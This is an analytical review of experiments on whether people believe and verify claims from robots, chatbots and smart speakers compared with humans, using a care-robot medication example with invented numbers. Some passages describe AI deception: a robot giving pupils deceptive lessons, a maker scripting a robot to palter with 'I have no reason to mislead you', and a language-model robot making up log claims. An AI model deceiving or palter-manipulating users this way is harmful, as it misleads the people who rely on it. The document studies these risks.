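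Under the no-lie assumption, a robot's lack of a mind is a reason to believe it, since something without wishes has no wish to deceive. Viewers did think the devices had less of a mind, rating the speaker's awareness of other people's wishes, thoughts and feelings at 3.91 out of seven for humans, 2.42 for smart speakers and 2.26 for robots. But viewers who credited a device with more awareness also found it a little more trustworthy, even when its information was false. Finkel and Krämer had expected a mind to count against a device that gave false information, because viewers might take it for a manipulator.

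This link was weak, and it disappeared for the robots once Finkel and Krämer controlled for other factors, such as how moral and humanlike each robot seemed. In the same analysis, viewers who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the robots as no more trustworthy than other viewers did, and as slightly less well-meaning. That makes sense if the heuristic is about accuracy, but it is a problem for using the heuristic as a stand-in for the no-lie assumption, because people who think robots can't deceive should presumably call them trustworthy.

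### Scientists, journalists and chatbots

The larger comparisons use text on a screen. In February 2024, researchers in Germany asked 1,059 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Some read answers from a chatbot called ChatAI, and others read the same answers from a human scientist on a site called Science Chat. On seven-point scales, readers rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the credibility of the scientist's information at 5.38 and the chatbot's at 4.96.

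The researchers had expected the chatbot to be rated higher than the scientist because people would see it as more objective. Instead, readers thought the scientist was more objective, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in trustworthiness and all of the gap in credibility. Impartiality may matter as much as Sundar supposed, and the scientist may have seemed more impartial. But the ratings of objectivity, trustworthiness and credibility were so closely correlated that all three may have measured the same general impression. The three ratings were also closely correlated in the team's earlier study, which tested a disclaimer.

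It also matters which human the machine is compared with. For political news, *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* found that people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI was less biased. Many people suspect journalists of taking sides, but few have reason to suspect a professor of bias about sunscreen. The sunscreen text also ended with a recommendation, and people may want human judgement for advice.

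Other experiments find no gap. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. In the full sample, ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sources. A difference appeared only among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic. This finding came from a *post hoc* analysis, one that researchers decide on after seeing the main results, and such analyses are more likely to turn up chance findings.

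People who endorsed the heuristic gave higher ratings of credibility, objectivity and accuracy across the whole sample, which included those who had read a human's tweet. This is also strange, because a belief about machines shouldn't make a human journalist seem more credible. Jung and colleagues conclude that the heuristic now depends less on whether the source is human or AI. But the questionnaire may partly measure a general readiness to believe things.

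An experiment with 233 people would miss a difference in credibility as large as the one in the sunscreen experiment about three times in ten, so this null result is compatible with the sunscreen finding. *The effects of AI attribution, source priming, and story topic* (Waddell, 2026) reports an experiment with 820 participants, which should have detected a difference of that size almost every time. Whether a news story named a human or an AI as its source still made no significant difference on most measures. Most likely, people rate a machine about as credible as a journalist and less credible than a scientist.

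An average of no difference can also result from two effects that cancel out. Lan and colleagues showed 506 residents of Beijing a social media post containing a conspiracy theory, attributed to either an AI or a human journalist. Readers applied both the positive and the negative heuristic more strongly to the AI. AI authorship raised the post's credibility by an estimated 0.18 points on a seven-point scale through the positive heuristic and lowered it by 0.21 through the negative one, for a net effect close to zero. These estimates rest on correlations between ratings that the same people gave in one sitting, so they don't prove that the heuristics caused the credibility judgements. But they do suggest that AI authorship could raise or lower credibility overall in a task that calls for only one of the two heuristics.

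Telling the woman "You took it at eight" may be such a task, because it requires a record and a clock rather than intuition or an understanding of context. If people trust machines with any task, they should trust them with this one, but none of these experiments tested a claim of this kind. The sunscreen result therefore doesn't show that she believes her robot less than she would believe a carer.

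### What a body, a face and a voice change

Sundar thought a humanlike appearance would weaken the machine heuristic, because people would stop expecting machine-like objectivity. Finkel and Krämer thought it would bring a robot's credibility closer to a human's. In their experiment, viewers found the robots no more or less credible than the smart speakers, perhaps because the robots did not seem human despite having a head and two arms. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, viewers gave NAO 1.40 and Pepper 1.55, compared with 1.39 for the disc-shaped Nest Mini and 1.98 for the Echo Show.

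Viewers who found a robot more humanlike also found it more credible, and human-likeness was one of the best predictors of all three ratings. Sundar's idea would suggest the opposite. The result may only mean that people who warm to a robot rate it higher on everything.

A more human voice seems to make little difference to whether people follow a machine's advice. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people descriptions of patients' symptoms and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses. An AI voice then recommended the same diagnosis or a different one, and participants chose again. One voice was lifelike, with audible breaths and the occasional German "ähm", and the other was flat and low. Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. The type of voice had no detectable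 effect on how often they changed it, although they found the two voices markedly different. Participants knew both voices belonged to an AI, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a voice were lifelike enough to make people forget this.

There is little evidence on how people respond to a robot in the same room. Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, showed 400 Americans a video of either a life-sized humanoid robot or a woman who had trained to copy the robot's delivery. Viewers rated whether the speaker had a mind, was capable of morality, could feel pain and was trustworthy, and Banks combined the ratings into one score out of seven. Among viewers who had not first seen a magazine cover praising the morals of robots, the woman scored 5.68 and the robot 2.83. Only one of the four ratings is about trust, so much of this gap may reflect the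 view that a woman can feel pain and a robot can't.

Banks then repeated the experiment in person with 42 students. The robot scored 2.99 and the woman only 4.11, but the robot's four ratings were no longer consistent with one another, so its combined score doesn't mean much. Participants commented on the hiss of the robot's air-driven muscles and its darting eyes. They also found the woman stiff and awkward, probably because she was still imitating a robot. The students differed from the video audience in age, background and training, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from meeting the robot face to face. Banks still takes the change as a warning against relying on videos, which Finkel and Krämer also used to present their robots.

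Viewers rated robots much as they rated smart speakers, so people probably judge a robot largely as one more machine when they first meet it. It is therefore reasonable to apply the findings on text chatbots to a short message from an unfamiliar robot, such as a museum guide. Applying them to a robot that someone has had at home for a year is less reasonable, because every experiment described here lasted minutes.

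Speech may also make a robot more believable. In the sunscreen experiment, readers found both the scientist's and the chatbot's answers more objective when the text appeared gradually, with typing indicators, than when it appeared all at once. A robot's speech is also gradual, but nobody has shown that the effect extends from typing to talking.

### Why people may rate a machine lower and still not check it

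People can find machines less credible than scientists without checking them more. They check a claim when their doubt exceeds a certain level, regardless of which source they find more credible. With the made-up figures from the first section, the woman goes to the kitchen when she thinks a claim has more than a 4.5% chance of being false. If her doubt is 2% for a doctor and 4% for the robot, she would rate the doctor as more credible but check neither of them. In the sunscreen experiment, even the chatbot's average ratings were about a point above the middle of the scale.

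Low ratings for goodwill are a particularly poor sign of suspicion. The scale that Finkel and Krämer used included the item "has my interests at heart", which its developers wrote with human speakers in mind, and Finkel and Krämer acknowledge that it may suit machines poorly. The woman would have to give her pill box a low score on this item too, yet she would use the pill box to check the robot. Someone who holds the no-lie assumption may both rate a robot low on goodwill and trust its statements because she thinks it has no intentions towards her, good or bad.

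If Levine is right that people believe what they are told by default, a user could give her robot a mediocre score when a researcher asks her to rate it, and the next day believe what it tells her about her tablet without thinking about that score.

Even users who have doubts may have no easy way to settle them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that people without medical training have few independent grounds for checking a diagnosis. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found a similar problem in real chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify how users replied to 368,644 answers that contained a claim or recommendation they could have checked. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time, and otherwise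 continued without visibly challenging it.

That 28.7% is not a rate of checking in the sense used here, because Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?" as a check and their records don't show whether anyone looked the answer up elsewhere. The study also had no human adviser to compare with the chatbots. But the records do show that answers rarely came with anything to check them against, and an answer spoken by a robot doesn't leave text to copy into a search engine.

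## Whether people check a robot's claims less

Believing a robot without checking isn't necessarily a mistake, since most statements are true and nobody has time to check them all. A low rate of checking is a problem only if people skip checks that were worth making.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* the chance that the check would reveal this, *H* the loss from acting on the false claim, and *c* the cost of checking. The rule in the first section left out *d*, as if every check worked.

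As before, *p* is the sum of *l*, the chance of a lie, and *e*, the chance of an honest error. With the first section's invented numbers, the carer's claim has a 5% chance of being false (1% for lies and 4% for mistakes), the robot's has a 4% chance (mistakes alone), and a missed dose does the woman 100 units of harm. If looking in the box would expose a false claim nine times in ten, it is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 units after the carer's claim and 0.04 × 0.9 × 100 = 3.6 units after the robot's.

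If walking to the kitchen takes her 1 unit of effort, she should check both the carer and the robot. The no-lie assumption changes what she should do only if the walk takes between 3.6 and 4.5 units, perhaps because her hip hurts. In the first section, she checked the carer and not the robot only because the effort happened to fall within a range like this.

The gap widens when a speaker has a strong motive to lie. A carer who has missed his round and fears for his job might lie one time in five. Checking the box is then worth 21.6 units, six times as much as after the robot's claim. But if he drops the tablet in the bin before he speaks, she will find an empty compartment and believe him. Lies can therefore be harder to catch than errors, which reduces the value of checking a speaker who might lie.

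Whether she checks too little depends on the real probabilities, not on her beliefs about them. If the robot is wrong only one time in 200, a look is worth 0.45 units and she is right not to check, even if she would be right to check a carer. Aroyo and colleagues quote a definition of overtrust that fits this reasoning: a person overtrusts a robot when she underestimates the loss from a mistake, the chance that the robot will make one, or both. She could also check too little because she overestimates the effort of checking or underestimates what a check would reveal.

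### A newsreader and a teacher

Two experiments with physical robots suggest that listeners can be very uncritical, though both measured whether people believed the robot, not whether they checked its claims. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in Broadcasting* describes a field experiment in Brazil in which forty people interacted with an expressive, non-humanlike robot that presented three news stories, one of them fabricated. Participants found the robot highly credible, and those who trusted it more were also more willing to accept robots as journalists. But participants did worse than chance at identifying the fabricated story. The researchers call this a "credibility paradox" and warn that people may scrutinize what a robot says less when they trust it.

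The meaning of a below-chance result depends on the task. People who judge each story separately and tend to believe what they hear will miss most fabrications, as truth-default theory predicts. But if they have to pick the false story out of three, this tendency would only leave them guessing, and they would be right a third of the time. To do worse, they would have to find the invented story more plausible than the real ones, and that may have more to do with the stories than with the robot.

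The paradox also depends on trust having caused the failure. The participants who trusted the robot most would have to have missed the fabrication most often. A human newsreader might have fooled them just as well, and it is unclear whether the experiment included one.

The same gap affects Salem and Sumi's classroom experiment, in which most pupils believed a robot that gave them eight deceptive lessons and two truthful ones. After each lesson, the pupils answered yes or no to questions such as "Did you believe the robot completely?" Salem and Sumi suspect that some pupils began to doubt a lesson only when they read the question. If so, the answers understate how much the pupils believed while listening.

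In the experiment, eleven pupils saw a robot with a humanlike face and eleven saw one with an anime face. Complete belief was more common with the humanlike face (p = .01). This fits poorly with the idea that people believe machines because machines have no motives, since a more humanlike face should make motives easier to imagine. But the comparison is weak. Each group's total combines repeated answers from the same eleven pupils, so the p value probably overstates the certainty of the result. The humanlike face also moved its mouth more visibly, which could also explain the difference.

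Some pupils did have doubts. One refused to believe that people eat penguins. Another asked, "Is there really such a thing called sugarcane juice?" Sugarcane juice does exist, and it was one of the few true things in those lessons. The pupil seems to have doubted it because it was unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity is a poor guide to what needs checking.

Younger children may be more discerning than this suggests. Brink and Wellman (2020), whom Salem and Sumi cite, found that young children's trust in a robot depends on how accurate it seems and how far they see it as an agent. But to prefer an accurate robot, a child must notice the other robot's mistakes, which she can do only when she already knows the right answer. The finding therefore shows whom a child will believe next, but not whether she would check a claim about something she doesn't know.

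### Following a robot against other evidence

The study closest to the pill case gave people a reason to doubt the robot from the start. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video of a Furhat robot that manages a family's health care. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers that the medicine is due at 5. Participants imagined they were the user and said what they would do. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's.

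Participants also said what they thought was the most likely reason for the conflict. The table shows the four most common kinds of answer and how many people in each group would still take the medicine at 4.

| Most likely reason | Participants | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made some other mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks or the time zone changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
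| The robot had a fault or wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into categories, none of which was a lie by the robot. That fits the premise that people don't think of lying when a machine seems to be wrong, but they might not think of it with a person either. If a husband told his wife that her tablet was due at 4, she would probably suspect a mix-up well before a lie. The study had no human speaker for comparison.

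Half of the participants saw the robot justify itself by citing a schedule change made from an iPad on the family's shared account. This explanation made them far more likely to suspect that someone else had altered the information (35%, against 5% of the others) and less likely to blame the user's memory (22% against 50%). As warranting theory would predict, knowing that other people could edit the robot's records led them to consider who might have done so. Their decisions changed much less. About 63% followed the robot, compared with 73% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

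Wang and colleagues see overtrust in the 16 people who blamed the robot and followed it anyway, and suggest that accepting a machine's instruction takes less effort than questioning it. But following the robot may have been reasonable. For many medicines, taking a dose an hour early is a small risk, and someone unsure of the time may prefer that to forgetting it. Participants were also relying on a fictional person's memory, which they had less reason to defend than their own. They could only choose between times, with no prescription label to read and no pharmacist to call, so the study measured which source they would rely on, not whether they would check.

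In an emergency, people may be able to check a robot's directions against a sign right in front of them. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016) that put participants in a realistic emergency with a guide robot. Participants strongly tended to follow the robot instead of the emergency signs, even though it had malfunctioned earlier. By the rule for checking, this looks like a clear mistake, because reading a sign takes a second and the loss from going the wrong way could be enormous.

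Following the robot is less clearly a mistake if people thought it had newer information. A robot might have information that a sign can't show, such as which corridor is full of smoke. Drivers in the Georgia Tech experiment gave a similar reason for obeying their robot. Aroyo and colleagues make a related point that changing an answer to match a robot's suggestion, as people did in one experiment, can be sensible if the robot is better informed. In Robinette's experiment, the robot's earlier faults should have made that seem less likely. Still, if the participants made a mistake, it was about the robot's competence rather than its honesty, which someone running from a fire has little reason to question.

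### Operators who could see the raw data

Studies that recorded checking itself come from research on control rooms rather than social robots. Psychologists in that field use the term *automation complacency* for monitoring and checking a machine less than its real reliability warrants. A related term, *automation bias*, means relying too heavily on a machine's advice when making decisions.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a valve or sensor failed, an automated aid gave three of the four groups a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute it stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the computer could log every check. The researchers also determined in advance which readings a student needed to verify each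 diagnosis, so they could judge whether the student had checked enough, which most studies of robots have no standard for doing.

As long as the aid was right, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings. They had reason to be careful, because the researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. Even so, the rate fell as checks took more work, from 97.6% when two readings were enough to 91.1% when the students also had to adjust the system to see how it responded. Over time they opened fewer readings, but they dropped only the unnecessary ones. People would behave roughly this way if they were weighing the effort of each check.

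Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted it, whereas 13 of the 14 who worked without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Yet 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. Students who missed it had spent less time on each reading than those who caught it, and Manzey and colleagues compare one form of this failure to "looking-but-not-seeing". In terms of the rule, these 11 students made the check, but *d* was low. The woman could make the same mistake if she glanced at her pill box expecting an empty compartment and didn't notice the tablet in it.

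Experiencing a machine's failure can make people check it more, but perhaps only for the same kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people do a similar task. During training, some experienced faults that did not set off the alarm, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarm, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did and were just as likely to accept a wrong one. Similarly, a woman whose robot once failed to give a reminder might start watching the clock but still believe the robot when it says that she has taken her tablet.

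Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not cure it, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. It arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for a nurse on a ward or a daughter who looks after her mother between two jobs.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, applies this research to hospital medicine cabinets that display which drugs a patient should receive. According to the article, users tend to forget that the display may depend on data that a person typed in. Someone reading a care robot's log could likewise forget that it depends on the woman's own "yes" to a reminder.

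Complacency in these settings comes from a low suspicion of *error*. A valve diagnosis involves no ulterior motive, and the students had nobody to suspect of one, yet many still accepted a false claim they could have caught. People can therefore check a machine too little for reasons unrelated to the no-lie assumption.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

Chatbots converse, so they are closer to social robots than a valve monitor is, and researchers can log which pages their users open. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot's answer was wrong for half of the questions. One question asked which individual man-eating animal was responsible for the most deaths, and the chatbot named the Anopheles mosquito, which isn't an individual animal. Participants could press a web search button or use any other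 source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most people either opened sources other than AI for all six questions (82 people) or never did (63). Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they opened other sources. They were somewhat more likely to do so when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. General trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor, and people with more of it consulted other sources less.

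This is the best evidence so far for the premise that people with less doubt check less, but it has limits. Participants rated their trust after the task, so what they found while checking could have influenced their ratings. The ratings also measured trust in general, which may have combined a belief that chatbots are competent with a belief that they are honest. And the many people who always or never checked don't seem to have decided claim by claim.

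Consulting another AI made people more accurate, but opening ordinary web pages did not. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead, so a web search was a check with a low *d*. Participants given a warm chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", agreed with wrong answers more often than those given a neutral one, but there was no sign that they checked less. If a friendly robot has the same effect, its users might open the pill box as often as anyone and still believe the robot over what they see.

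Other recordings suggest much less checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and logged how they used the references. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of only about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references.

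The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened. People apparently check a chatbot's answers on pages it didn't link to, so counting clicks on its references will miss most of their checks. The 12 students may also have felt that they already knew enough to answer questions such as why leaves change colour.

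Without help, people don't seem to check wrong answers more than right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty, in which participants who saw no such display checked both kinds of answer about equally. One display, which marked uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer, led people to click on links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, and to do about twice as many web searches when the answer was wrong. When a robot says "you took it at eight," nothing comparable marks its uncertainty. The robot could sound less sure when its log is incomplete, but only if its designers had it track how complete the log is.

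In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents said they double-checked AI answers to a moderate degree. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI responses are accurate "unless proven otherwise". That statement is close to Levine's truth default, but a questionnaire is a poor way to test for it, because people may not know when they believe something without thinking about it.

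Older people may check what a machine tells them against what they already know. *Tell Me How You Feel* (2022) describes a trial of Rita, a voice assistant that presented news to older adults. They judged the credibility of the news this way, and nobody asked where it came from. This was a reasonable test because most of the news was already familiar to them. It would fail if a robot made a claim about whether someone had taken her pill that morning and she couldn't remember.

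### Separating lies from other reasons not to check

None of these studies separates the belief that a machine won't lie from other reasons people might check its claims less, such as finding its answer convenient, thinking it competent or having no way to check.

The pupils in Japan and the people who watched the medication video had no way to check, so their belief or obedience doesn't show that they would have left a pill box unopened if they could have checked it. The control-room and chatbot experiments did let people check, and they suggest how much convenience matters, since even students explicitly told to check did so less when it took more work. *The Decision to Verify* describes another experiment, by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people who answered medical questions with access to an AI looked things up less, and did worse, than people without one. But any ready answer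 might reduce searching, so a fair test would give the comparison group the same answer from a doctor.

Competence is the hardest of the three to separate from honesty. Participants' ratings of how difficult a question was for the chatbot approximate *e*, and these ratings did predict checking. No study here has a comparable measure of *l*. Wang and colleagues' open question about the cause of the conflict could have revealed suspicions of lying, but participants answered it only after they knew that something was wrong.

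A better experiment would have a robot and a person make the same claim, tell participants that both had been wrong equally often, and make the pill box equally easy to reach. Any remaining difference in how many people open the box would then be hard to explain by competence or convenience. But the difference may be too small to detect if the person is an ordinary carer.

With the invented numbers from the start of this section, the difference in checking between the ordinary carer and the robot would be small. Suppose that the effort of walking to the box is spread evenly between 0 and 10 units across participants, and that everyone follows the rule. Then 45% would look in the box after the ordinary carer's claim and 36% after the robot's. Researchers would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than twice the 199 who took part in the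 whole experiment behind *The Decision to Verify*. If the carer feared for his job, everyone would check his claim and still only 36% would check the robot's, so a few dozen people would be enough.

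## What disclaimers do and fail to do

A company that wants its customers to check a care robot's claims more often could have the robot remind them to. Notices cost little, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States already require some AI systems to give one. But notices differ in content, and some could lead customers to check less, even if what they say is true.

### Three kinds of notice

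An *identity disclosure* tells the user she is dealing with a machine. A *reliability disclaimer* warns her that the machine may be wrong, like OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A *control disclosure* tells her who else decides what the machine says, for example that the care agency can edit the robot's log.

A reliability disclaimer should raise *e*, the chance she gives to an honest error. That gives her another reason to look in the box, but it doesn't challenge the no-lie assumption. A control disclosure does so directly, and should raise *l*, the chance she gives to a lie, because it draws her attention to people who may have motives to lie.

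An identity disclosure changes nothing if she already knows that she is talking to a machine. If she doesn't, she starts judging its claims as a machine's instead of a person's, which can reduce her doubt. Suppose her reminders come by telephone and she thinks the voice is a carer's. With the invented numbers used so far, checking the box after a carer's claim is worth 4.5 units. If the effort of walking to the box is 4 units, she goes. If the voice then says it is an automated assistant, checking is worth only 3.6 units, because she thinks that machines make as many mistakes as carers but never lie, so she doesn't go.

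The disclosure would have the opposite effect if she thought machines made more mistakes than carers. If she put the chance of a mistake at 6%, a look would be worth 5.4 units. In general, an identity disclosure reduces checking when it lowers suspicion of lies more than it raises suspicion of errors.

### "I am a machine"

The best evidence that disclosing a machine's identity could reduce checking comes from Hebbel-Seeger's podcast experiment, in which listeners who knew that AI had made the podcast reported less need to fact-check it. Sundar and Kim's flight-booking experiment also suggests this, because people who believed in the machine heuristic were more willing to give their card details to an agent they knew was a machine. Neither experiment involved a robot or recorded whether participants checked anything.

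With children, the effect on trust was the opposite. *Transparent robots* (2023) describes an experiment in which 276 children aged eight to ten talked to a social robot. The robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children trusted it less and felt less close to it than the others did. In an earlier experiment with 144 children and a NAO robot, such information also lowered trust but did not change closeness.

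The explanation made children see the robot as less humanlike, and this statistically accounted for the fall in their trust. If they had trusted robots because a thing without a mind can't want to deceive them, the explanation should have raised their trust. Finkel and Krämer's adult viewers showed a weak version of the same pattern, finding devices with more of a mind slightly more trustworthy.

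This is only weak evidence against the idea that an identity disclosure strengthens the no-lie assumption. Eight-year-olds may not reason about motives as adults do, and the robot told them much more than that it was a machine. Trust in a robot as a companion can also fall without reducing belief in its statements. For example, a child who has just learned that the robot has no feelings may stop telling it secrets but still accept what it says about the capital of Peru.

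Among adults, being open about a robot often raises trust. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), people placed more moral trust in a robot when it was highly transparent than when it was not (d = 0.38), so the average person in the high-transparency group gave a higher rating than about 65% of the other group. Kox et al. (2024) found that transparency made trust in a robot higher and more stable, and reduced the loss of trust when the robot did something unexpected. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, people who debated a moral dilemma with a robot rated it as more competent when a screen showed additional information, but the information did not change how warm it seemed or how much of a mind they thought it had.

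These robots did more than disclose their identity, so the results don't show what saying only "I am a machine" would do. But the moral trust result suggests that people may see a robot that is frank about one thing as frank about everything. Such frankness doesn't necessarily help people understand the robot. In an online study of a robot that gave medical recommendations, openness about the robot seemed to make it more effective, but participants still understood little about how it reached its decisions.

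A maker could exploit this. Suppose the woman's robot tells her, "I'm only a machine, so I have no reason to mislead you." This may well be literally true, but it is also a palter if the maker chose it to stop her from wondering about the maker's reasons. Even "Remember, I am just a robot", which Babel and colleagues put at their lowest level of deception, could have this effect on someone who already believes that robots don't lie.

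### "I may be wrong"

Two experiments on warnings about accuracy seem to disagree. Spence, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Machine Heuristic*, primed people's suspicion about whether news from a robot would be true. Those with low suspicion found the robot more credible, which made them more inclined to act on what it had told them. So suspicion matters even when the speaker is a machine. The experiment measured people's intentions, not their actions, and suspicion about whether news is true covers both lies and mistakes.

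In October 2023, four months before the sunscreen experiment, the same German team tested a written disclaimer and found that it had almost no effect. The 508 participants read answers about sunscreen from the same chatbot, ChatAI. Half of them first read that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer. The researchers expected this half to rate the chatbot as less trustworthy and less objective, and its information as less credible.

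The team measured the effects with Cohen's *f*. For two groups of equal size, *f* is half the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. The team decided in advance that an effect below *f* = .15 would be too small to matter.

| Rating | Effect of the disclaimer (*f*) | Statistically significant? | Effect of attitude towards chatbots (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the chatbot | .07 | No | .55 |
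| Credibility of the information | .06 | No | .51 |
| Objectivity of the chatbot | .10 | Yes, but below the threshold | .49 |

An *f* of .07 is a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. People's existing attitude toward chatbots mattered far more, accounting for about 23% of the variance in trustworthiness, compared with about 0.5% for the disclaimer.

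The disclaimer seems to have done little, but the researchers' conclusion that it did not affect these ratings "at all" is slightly too strong. All three differences were in the predicted direction, and the one for objectivity was significant (the article reports p = .021, but its test statistic implies about .034). By a rough calculation, the data on trustworthiness are compatible with anything from no effect to one about as large as the threshold.

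Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question that checked whether they remembered being told about ChatAI's data sources. Excluding them left the results essentially the same, which suggests that inattention was not the whole problem. But only about 230 participants remained, and a sample that size would miss an effect right at the threshold about four times in ten.

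Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about checking. Everything ChatAI told its user was correct. An ideal disclaimer would make people doubt false claims without weakening their belief in true ones, and an experiment with only true claims can't detect this. The researchers also measured ratings and gave readers nothing to check. A notice could remind a reader to look up nanoparticles without lowering her opinion of the chatbot. OpenAI's notice explicitly advises users to check important information, whereas the German one warned only about data and quality.

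### Why suspicion and a disclaimer can have different effects

The two results are compatible under Levine's sequence, in which a trigger may or may not push a listener past the threshold for suspicion. Spence and colleagues set out to create suspicion and measured its effects, whereas the German team supplied a possible trigger and measured whether it had any effect. The disclaimer may have failed to raise suspicion at all, in which case suspicion could still affect belief as strongly as Spence and colleagues found.

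The German team offers three explanations for the failure. Readers may have found the information plausible and so had no reason to think about where it came from. They may have overlooked or ignored the notice, as people often do with labels that mark an article as sponsored or misleading. Or the notice may have been too general. Other research gives some support to this third explanation, because warnings about specific claims work better than general ones. People have also judged a scientific paper's credibility more critically when told that it was a preprint, meaning that other scientists hadn't reviewed it yet. The preprint label describes a particular paper, while "data sources unknown" applies to every answer ChatAI gives.

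The experiments also differ in their material: one used a robot reading news, and the other used a chatbot's text about a product that most participants considered unimportant. By late 2023, many people had also seen ChatGPT's warning often enough to stop noticing it. Choosing between these explanations would require an experiment that tested both kinds of warning with the same robot.

### Specific warnings and constant ones

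A warning that accompanies every statement does little because it can't help the user tell the false statements from the true ones. It can, however, raise her general doubt about the robot when she first hears it.

Suppose that 4% of the robot's claims about tablets are false, and that it can tell when its log is incomplete. It then adds "I have no record of your answer this morning" to 80% of its false claims and 10% of its true ones (again, the numbers are invented). When the woman hears the warning, the chance that the claim is false is

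(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

When she doesn't hear a warning, the chance that the claim is false is about 0.9%. A look in the box is worth 22.5 units after a warning and 0.8 units without one. Before there were warnings, a look was worth 3.6 units, so if avoiding the walk is worth 4 units to her, she would never have gone. With warnings, she goes on about one morning in eight and checks four out of five false claims.

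If the effort of the walk counts as only 1 unit, the same warning makes her check less. She used to look every morning, but now she looks only when the robot warns her, and she misses one false claim in five. That may be a fair trade for seven mornings in the chair, though her daughter might not agree. The rate is also one in five only if the robot's warnings are as good as she thinks they are.

The display of uncertainty that led people to check wrong answers more often than right ones worked this way, though its effect was much smaller than in the example. A robot can warn her about a missing record only if it tracks what its log contains. A robot that runs on a language model may make up "I have no record of your answer" as easily as "You took it at eight", unless its makers tie the warning to the log.

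### Timing, habit and the spoken word

A warning can come when the user unpacks the robot, at the start of each conversation, alongside a claim the robot makes, or after a mistake. The company in Nyholm and colleagues' weather example put its warning in small print. That may help the company in a dispute with the family, but an older person is unlikely to think of the warning when choosing a coat.

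Most research on timing concerns admissions made after the fact. In an experiment by Klein et al. (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat-based AI assistant that made mistakes. They trusted it more when it admitted its mistakes than when it didn't, and early admissions tended to work better than late ones. If a care robot promptly says "I was wrong about Tuesday", the woman learns of the mistake, but she may then believe the robot more readily on Wednesday. Whether that is good depends on whether the robot has become more reliable.

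The effect of habit is harder to assess from this research because participants encountered each notice only once or a few times. People probably wouldn't keep listening to the same sentence every morning for a year. If a notice never changes and nothing bad follows, ignoring it is not a mistake, because it adds no information. If something does go wrong, such as a headache at noon, the person might listen again for a week.

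Speech could make a notice harder to miss. Someone can skip a line of grey text under a chat window, but a robot can say its warning immediately before the claim. But listeners can't reread a spoken warning, and a person with hearing loss or dementia may lose track of it before it ends. The robot's voice may also soften the warning. Earlier research found that people think less badly of a robot after a mistake if it explains aloud why the error happened, and *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) raises the possibility that speaking protects people's opinion of a robot even without an explanation. If so, "I may be wrong" in a friendly voice may reassure people more than the same words on a label.

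Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) point out that people who encounter a robot can't easily tell what it can do. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), by Matouš Jelínek and Kerstin Fischer, describes an attempt to compare ways a robot can adjust people's trust during a conversation. Twenty-four participants played a guessing game with a small humanoid robot called JD. They could win a chocolate but stood to lose it if they failed to guess correctly what the robot presented. The robot used a different strategy in each of the game's five parts, and one strategy was to be transparent about itself. The chocolate gave players a reason to care whether the robot was reliable, which the sunscreen readers lacked. However, twenty-four people are too few to compare five strategies precisely.

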